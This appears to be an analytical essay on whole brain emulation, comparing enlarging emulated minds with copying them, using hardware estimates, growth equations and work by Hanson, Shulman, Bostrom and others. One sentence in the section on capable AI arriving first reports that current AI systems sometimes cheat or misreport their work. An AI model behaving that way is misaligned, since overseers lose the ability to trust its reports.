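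The first attempt would probably fail, and the operator could not always tell early on. Seizures would end a trial within minutes, but it might take years of study to distinguish tissue that learns slowly from tissue that will never be useful. Testing ten designs at once for five subjective years would require up to 480,000 chips, or about 1 percent of the world total expected at the end of 2026. At five times real time, the trial would take one year and cost up to $8.4 billion. A second round of designs would need another year of learning, however quickly the engineers redesigned the wiring.

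## Whether amplification would outpace copying

An operator might wait years to find out whether an enlarged emulation works, when ordinary copies could be doing useful work on the same hardware instead. Amplification would outpace copying only if the better minds were worth more than the extra copies that the same hardware and time could have provided.

### Copying's head start

Copying an emulation would be fast. If its saved state takes up 3 to 5 petabytes, as the informal estimate suggests, a thousand 400-gigabit-per-second links could transfer it to more chips in one to two minutes, and the copy could start work immediately.

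The operator can also choose whom to copy. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a reply to a critical review by the economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson writes that the best analogy for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive today. The operator could get copies of exceptional people just by scanning them, so an amplified emulation would have to compete with those copies.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes another gain that requires no knowledge of how the brain works. How well people work depends on how tired, bored or distracted they are. An operator could save an emulation's state regularly, find the state in which she worked best, and start a fresh copy from it for every short task. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. The operator would delete each copy when it finished,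 so the method works best with emulations who do not mind their copies being deleted.

On today's hardware, copying would still start slowly. The roughly 40 million H100-equivalents expected worldwide at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations if they did nothing else, and 1 percent of that hardware could run about 20. The cheaper computers had become by the time the first emulation ran, the faster copying could go.

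Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, explored this by simulating 100,000 futures and recording which requirement was met last and how many emulations a million dollars could then run. In 56 percent of the futures, computing power came last, and a million dollars could run at most one emulation. When scanning or neuroscience came last, computers had had time to get cheaper, so a million dollars typically ran up to 1,000 emulations. In extreme cases it ran billions, though Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take those cases. The main obstacle today seems to be experimental data, so the first emulation may well arrive when there is more computing power than it needs.

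### Hanson's copying economy

Hanson described how copying might transform the economy in "Emulations Go Foom", a 2008 blog post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In his scenario, several projects race to build an emulation, and the winner is probably no more than a year ahead of its nearest rival. The winner's engineers then try many ways of simplifying the program, checking each time that the emulation stays sane. Once an emulation costs much less than a human professional, some project starts selling the emulation's labour.

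Suppose an emulation costs $50 an hour to run and can do work that pays $200. Each copy then earns its owner $150 an hour, so owners keep making more copies. The new workers push wages down, and their demand for chips pushes hardware prices up. Copying stops being profitable when the hourly wage equals the running cost, perhaps at $80. From then on, a typical emulation earns just enough to pay for its own hardware.

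In this scenario, minds change little even as their numbers grow very rapidly. Hanson grants that many ways to expand and reorganise minds would exist, and that a rich economy would explore them. But he expects people to find the easy improvements first, leaving others that would be "very hard to crack".

*The Age of Em* predicts that such an economy would double in size every month or faster. Caplan objected that zoning, regulation and scarce natural resources would prevent this. Hanson replied that similar obstacles had delayed farming and industry without stopping them. That is a good answer to the claim that faster growth is impossible, but it gives no reason to expect a doubling time of one month. Computing hardware, which limits copying, is growing quickly but more slowly than this. The commentator who made the informal estimate expects the world's stock to rise from 40 million to 100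 million H100-equivalents during 2027, a doubling time of about nine months.

Hardware growth also determines whether amplification would seem slow. A contributor to a mailing list argued in *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?* that amplifying emulations would take a long time by the standards of an emulation society, which could get more brainpower by running more copies or speeding them up. An enlarged emulation might need five months to three years to learn to use its new neurons. In that time, the number of ordinary copies could double 5 to 36 times if hardware doubled every month, but at most four times if it doubled every nine months.

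### Copies that improve copies

Carl Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008) replies that Hanson underestimates how much copied researchers would improve the emulations. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the project that built her no longer has to recruit experts. It can run her at high speed while she learns a new field, then copy her as many times as its hardware allows. Shulman imagines a government giving the project much of the country's computing capacity, enough for millions of copies. A few thousand people were already making good progress, so he expects this much larger workforce to multiply the emulations' efficiency and abilities, which would make the workforce more productive.

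He describes the feedback with three quantities. The project's knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving emulations. Its hardware is h, and e is the number of effective researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e,

where e rises as s does. If e is proportional to s, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times as much hardware makes each interval a tenth as long. If e rises more slowly than s, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

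Shulman's scenario of millions of copies depends on emulations becoming much cheaper. By today's estimates, a million emulations would need 20 billion H100-equivalents, or 500 times the expected stock. But his scenario begins only when an emulation costs less than a skilled worker, and $200 an hour rents 100 chips. If an emulation could run on 100 chips, the stock expected at the end of 2027 could run a million. However, 100 H100s have only eight terabytes of memory, less than half a bit for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses. Better programming could not fit a faithful emulation into that space, so most of the saving would have to come from cheaper memory.

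Shulman's e also combines two kinds of progress. It rises if engineers fit more emulations onto each chip or make each emulation a better researcher. A takeoff driven only by the first kind would still be copying.

Yudkowsky argued in the debate with Hanson that these improvements would go together. Hanson expected engineers to make emulations cheaper by several orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that any technology able to do this without driving the emulations insane would be "powerful enough to upgrade the uploads". Hanson answered that the savings would come mostly from removing unnecessary detail, because the first emulations would probably be more faithful than they needed to be.

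Hanson has the stronger argument here. An engineer who simplifies a neuron model can compare it with the original and reject it if the two behave differently. Someone trying to make the emulation more intelligent has no original to compare it with. Simplifying the models would still help with amplification, since it would produce good tests of sanity and show which details matter.

#### How hard each improvement would be

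In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expresses the speed of progress as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If emulations do the research, optimisation power grows with their total ability. If recalcitrance stays constant, their ability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in step with ability, they improve by the same amount each year, and if it rises faster, progress slows.

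Copying has low recalcitrance at first, since twice the money buys roughly twice the computers. The recalcitrance of amplification is unknown. Bostrom found even the difficulty of building an emulation hard to estimate, and thought the outlook would become much clearer once someone had emulated an insect's brain.

Research on AI provides some numbers for a similar feedback loop. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the equation

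dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers help, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If software does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and progress speeds up whenever λ is greater than β. Averaging estimates that Ho and Whitfill made for three subfields of AI, Chan and colleagues get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.

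*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses much less favourable values for technology in general, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. The table shows what each pair of values would imply if emulations worked on improving emulations and the first doubling of quality took a year.

| If improving emulations is like improving | Each doubling takes | Time for three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| AI software | 76% as long as the last | 2.3 years |
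| Technology in general | 3.1 times as long as the last | 14 years |

Nobody knows which is closer. Even for AI, the uncertainty ranges for two of the three subfields include values at which progress would slow down. Chan and colleagues also warn that some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware, because computing power grew rapidly during the period studied.

The need for experiments is likely to slow amplification more than it slows AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine whether automated AI researchers would run short of computing power for their experiments. Chan and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They add that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow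 this way, because researchers can often use small AI models to predict how large ones will behave.

In amplification research, every human test subject would need as much hardware as a researcher, and one with an enlarged mind would need at least twice as much. Speeding up the researchers would not shorten their subjective wait for results. If subjects and researchers both run at five times real time, an experiment that takes five subjective years for the subject also takes five subjective years for the researchers.

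### Two copies or one doubled brain

An emulation with twice as many neurons would use at least as much hardware as two ordinary ones. Two copies rarely get twice as much research done as one, because they duplicate some of each other's work and have to wait for each other's results. If output grows as the number of workers to the power λ, two copies produce 2^λ times as much as one. With λ = 0.5, that is 1.41 times, so the doubled brain would have to do at least 1.41 times the work of an ordinary one to use its hardware as well as two copies would.

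If each neuron also had 20 percent more synapses, the doubled brain would need the hardware of 2.4 copies. The table shows how much work it would have to do in each case, relative to one ordinary emulation.

| λ | To match two copies | To match 2.4 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.55 |
| 0.75 | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| 1.4 | 2.64 | 3.41 |

The evidence about λ is inconsistent. Hanson has argued that, where people have measured it, research progress grows more like the square root of the number of researchers, which would make λ about 0.5. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.75, and Whitfill and Wu assume that λ is at most 1. The figure of 1.40 for AI research would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. That is hard to believe of two copies working on the same problem, and the figure may result from counting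 researchers by the number of people who published papers.

The exponent probably also falls as the workforce grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a rapidly growing population of researchers would first divide up the tasks easiest to do in parallel, leaving later arrivals with tasks that are harder to share. The ten-thousandth copy might then be almost useless even if the tenth was very useful, so amplification would be more attractive in a large workforce than in a small one.

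#### What extra ability is worth

Studies of ordinary jobs give a rough idea of how output depends on ability. In 1990 John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch estimated that in the most complex jobs, one SD of performance amounts to about 48 percent of average output. In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between intelligence tests and job performance at 0.51, but in 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered it to 0.31. If a change raises an average worker's intelligence by d SDs, we would expect it to multiply her output by

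1 + 0.48 × r × d,

where r is that correlation. The table applies this to three of the gains in IQ predicted earlier for a doubled brain.

| Predicted gain in IQ | Output if r = 0.31 | Output if r = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| 36 points | 1.36 | 1.59 |
| 75 points | 1.74 | 2.22 |

With λ = 0.5, the central prediction of 36 points puts the doubled brain close to the break-even value of 1.41. With λ = 0.75, the doubled brain does worse than two copies, and at 20 points it does worse for both values of λ. These figures already assume that the enlargement works, that the whole correlation between brain size and intelligence is causal, and that it extends far beyond the normal range. On this evidence, doubling a brain looks like a mediocre use of hardware for ordinary professional work.

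Amplification looks even worse for someone who is already exceptional. If r = 0.31, a person 3 SD above average would do 1.45 times the average amount of work. Adding 36 IQ points would raise this to 1.80 times, only 25 percent more.

The formula may be too pessimistic about research, because a few people make a large share of important discoveries. In a long-running American study of talented children, among those who scored in the top 1 percent in mathematics, the top quarter later earned more doctorates and patents than the bottom quarter. Ability therefore continues to matter well above the level of a typical professional. Hanson cautions that researchers' records exaggerate differences in ability, because some people publish far more than others partly through luck. Copies of a famous scientist assigned to other fields might be much less successful than she was.

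Amplification would compete more easily with copying if it did not require enlarging the emulation. A change to an emulation's learning rates or neuromodulators need not use extra hardware. If the change made the emulation 5 percent better without side effects, the operator would gain 5 percent from every copy that adopted it.

### Problems that more people do not solve

Copies are most useful for work that divides into parts, such as testing 10,000 compounds, checking a long program for mistakes or reading everything published about a disease. They are much less useful when the whole difficulty is finding a single idea. If each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one of a hundred copies will succeed is 63 percent. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, it is only about one in 10,000.

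Even this overstates the benefit of copying, because copies of one person are not independent. They have learned the same methods and are likely to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them may spend a year failing in much the same way. An operator could improve the odds of success by scanning many different people, or by having the copies study different subjects first.

Now suppose that enlargement raised each mind's chance of finding the proof from one in a million to one in a thousand. The hardware that runs a hundred ordinary copies could run fifty doubled ones, which together would have about a 5 percent chance, roughly 500 times that of the ordinary copies. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how amplification could use hardware less efficiently than copying for most work and still be the only practical way to solve certain problems.

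Chan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for AI. For simplicity, they assume that a more capable system is equivalent to a proportionally larger number of researchers. They call this assumption potentially questionable, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. If so, their model understates the value of gains in capability.

It is harder to say how many important problems are like this. Scientists have often solved problems too large for any one person by dividing them into parts and writing down intermediate results. A problem that no one has solved may need a more capable mind, or it may only need a better instrument or another decade of work in a neighbouring field. Enlargement would matter most for problems that even the most capable people scanned could not solve, but it would then have to improve a mind beyond the human range, where the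 evidence is weakest.

### How copying could pay for amplification

An economy in which emulations can be copied would reward anyone who found a way to make them more productive. Once wages have fallen to the cost of hardware, an ordinary emulation earns just enough to rent the hardware it runs on. An emulation who is 10 percent more productive on the same hardware can pay 10 percent more for it. As her copies rent more hardware, its price rises until ordinary emulations can no longer afford to run. Shulman concludes that in a perfectly competitive market, even a modest advantage would allow a new lineage to displace the old ones.

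The same competition makes research costs difficult to recover. If the improved emulation copied herself without limit, wages would fall until she too earned only enough to pay for her hardware, and her customers would receive most of the benefit. Patents could help, but piracy would be very tempting because a stolen copy would provide an entire workforce. Shulman thinks a large group of copies with the same goals could avoid the problem by agreeing to limit their numbers and spending the profits on further experiments. Hanson doubted that early emulations would cooperate so closely, pointing out that twins fight and people who share an ideology split into factions.

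Some amplification would be worthwhile even without sales, if the operator already ran enough emulations. With λ = 0.5, increasing output by 10 percent through copying takes 21 percent more hardware, so an operator with 1,000 emulations would need another 210. The evolutionary search described earlier would occupy the hardware of about 100 emulations for a year. If it produced a 10 percent improvement that used no extra hardware, it would save this operator as much hardware time as the search used in about six months. An operator with only 50 emulations would need nearly ten years to save that much.

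Copying could also supply the researchers. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on brain emulation. One percent of the hardware expected at the end of 2027 could run 50 emulated neuroscientists. At five times real time, they would do 250 person-years of work a year, about half as much as the whole field does now. They could study recordings of their own emulated brains, which would be more detailed than any recordings from a living volunteer. Shulman suggests that a secretive project could pay for such work by selling books, games and music online without revealing who made them.

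An operator who can wait can therefore pursue both copying and amplification. Copying brings in money and research staff, and as additional copies become less useful, improving the emulations becomes a better investment. Once an amplified emulation has spent years learning, it would also be easy to make any number of fully trained copies of it.

### A few large minds or many small ones

Participants in the online exchange about Hanson's scenario argued that amplification might arrive before there were many copies. The participant who expected an emulation's speed to rise almost in proportion to its number of processors thought that people would pay more for fast thinking than for additional workers, so a data centre would run a few very fast emulations. A handful of them, as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann, would soon work out how to enlarge their own brains. Larger brains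 could use more processors, so the number of minds would stay small.

Another participant added that a mind enlarged in this way might look from the outside like several brains working together, although it would consider itself one person. The critic had argued that any part of a brain that could run with little communication would amount to a separate brain. They were partly arguing about what counts as one mind. Performance depends on how much the parts communicate, because two brains that exchange only a little information can do little more than two colleagues.

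The argument that amplification would outpace copying depends on large speed-ups. At a thousand times real time, a few emulations could complete a century of neuroscience in five weeks. At five times, they would need 20 years, and an operator would have plenty of time to buy more hardware and run more copies. The participant who expected a few fast minds became less sure after learning how much parallel hardware already existed. If signals between chips limit emulations to a small multiple of human speed, data centres will probably fill with copies before anyone learns to build larger minds.

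Enlarging minds might still overtake copying them later. An enlarged brain can combine what it knows without putting it into words, whereas copies have to explain their ideas to one another. If discussion takes up much of a team's time, one larger mind could be a better use of resources than its performance on individual tests suggests. No experiment has measured how large this advantage would be.

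### If capable AI comes first

Hanson's scenario assumes that emulations arrive before other forms of human-level AI. He once estimated that at past rates of progress, conventional AI would need two to four centuries to reach human ability in a typical subfield. Evidence from 2026 counts heavily against that estimate. Chan and colleagues report that the best AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. The developer Anthropic says AI systems carried out 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. The systems still fail at some tasks that experienced researchers can complete, and they sometimes cheat or misreport their work. But a human emulation is probably decades away, so AI has a long time to improve first.

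The commentator who made the informal estimate expects AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and thinks it would make emulations uncompetitive. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a current leading AI model. An AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours at $40,000 an hour.

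Chan and colleagues make a similar calculation for a future AI workforce. They estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that could last up to eight hours. If AI systems were as good as top researchers and needed no more computing power than today's, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million top researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. By comparison, all the AI chips in the world could run only about 2,000 emulations.

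If AI can already do the work for a tiny fraction of the price, increasing an emulation's output by 40 or even 100 percent would make no commercial difference. An emulated person who wanted to solve harder problems, like a living person, would probably do better to ask an AI system for help than to enlarge her brain.

#### How AI could help

AI could also make amplification easier. It could take over most of the work of tracing neurons through brain images, which now takes people hours per cell. It could also design experiments, fit neuron models and perhaps find patterns in an emulation's activity that show how the mind reasons. Researchers might then use that understanding to choose which changes to make, instead of relying on trial and error.

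The commentator estimates that even with superintelligent AI, producing the first human emulation would take at least six months, and more likely over a year, because the physical work is slow. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, preparing a human brain for imaging takes weeks, and a cautious team would test the whole process on mice first. AI also could not skip the years of learning that enlargement might require, unless it could calculate what the new synapses should eventually look like. Nobody knows how to do that, and an AI that could would probably have surpassed the emulation already.

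#### Would emulation research speed up AI?

Some people worry that emulation research would help AI long before anyone ran a complete emulation. Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, notes that emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, all of which could also speed up AI modelled on the brain. A partial understanding of the cortex might be enough to build a new kind of AI, while a working emulation would need every important detail to be right. Bostrom raised the same concern in *Superintelligence*.

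This argument was stronger when progress in AI seemed likely to depend on neuroscience. Today's leading systems have advanced with little help from brain scans, and the commentator estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day. That figure is a guess at the average effect, and a single discovery about how the brain learns could matter far more. But if capable AI arrives first anyway, partial emulations will have little chance to start the race.

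Complete emulations could still lead to AI that replaced them. Salamon argues that an emulation society would not be stable, because if human researchers can design advanced AI, emulated researchers can do it faster. Commenting on Hanson's scenario, Shulman asked whether a million fast copies, with working brains to experiment on, could really fail to build a superhuman AI. They might find building one easier than improving themselves, since nobody designed the brain to be easy to modify.

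#### A halt to AI development

The commentator thinks emulations would be valuable in one situation, a worldwide halt to further AI development. Governments might agree to a halt because they feared losing control of AI. Emulations could then do trusted intellectual work that AI was no longer allowed to do, and chips built for AI would become available to run them. Amplification might create minds that were more capable than any human but still had human values.

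The commentator doubts that this would be safer than building AI carefully, because small chemical changes can already alter someone's personality, and making a person much more intelligent would require larger changes. Salamon is more hopeful. She argues that emulated people would at least be a relatively familiar kind of mind, and that the leader in a race could use fast emulations to develop safety measures. A leader who was four years ahead would have 4,000 subjective years to prepare if its emulations ran at a thousand times human speed, but 20 if they ran at five times human speed.

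A halt would also have to last long enough. The commentator assumes a constant risk that the halt will collapse and 12 months to build the first emulation. Even at five times real time, an enlarged emulation would then need about another year if it had to learn for five subjective years, or three more years if it had to learn for 15. The table shows the chance that the halt would still be in force at each stage.

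| Stage | If halts last one year on average | If halts last ten years on average |
|---|---|---|
| First emulation, after 1 year | 37% | 90% |
| Enlarged emulation, after 2 years | 14% | 82% |
| Enlarged emulation, after 4 years | 2% | 67% |

Ordinary copies would be available as soon as the first emulation worked, so a short halt would favour copying. The commentator sees only about a 1 percent chance that emulations will be useful and that governments will also coordinate well enough to sustain a halt.
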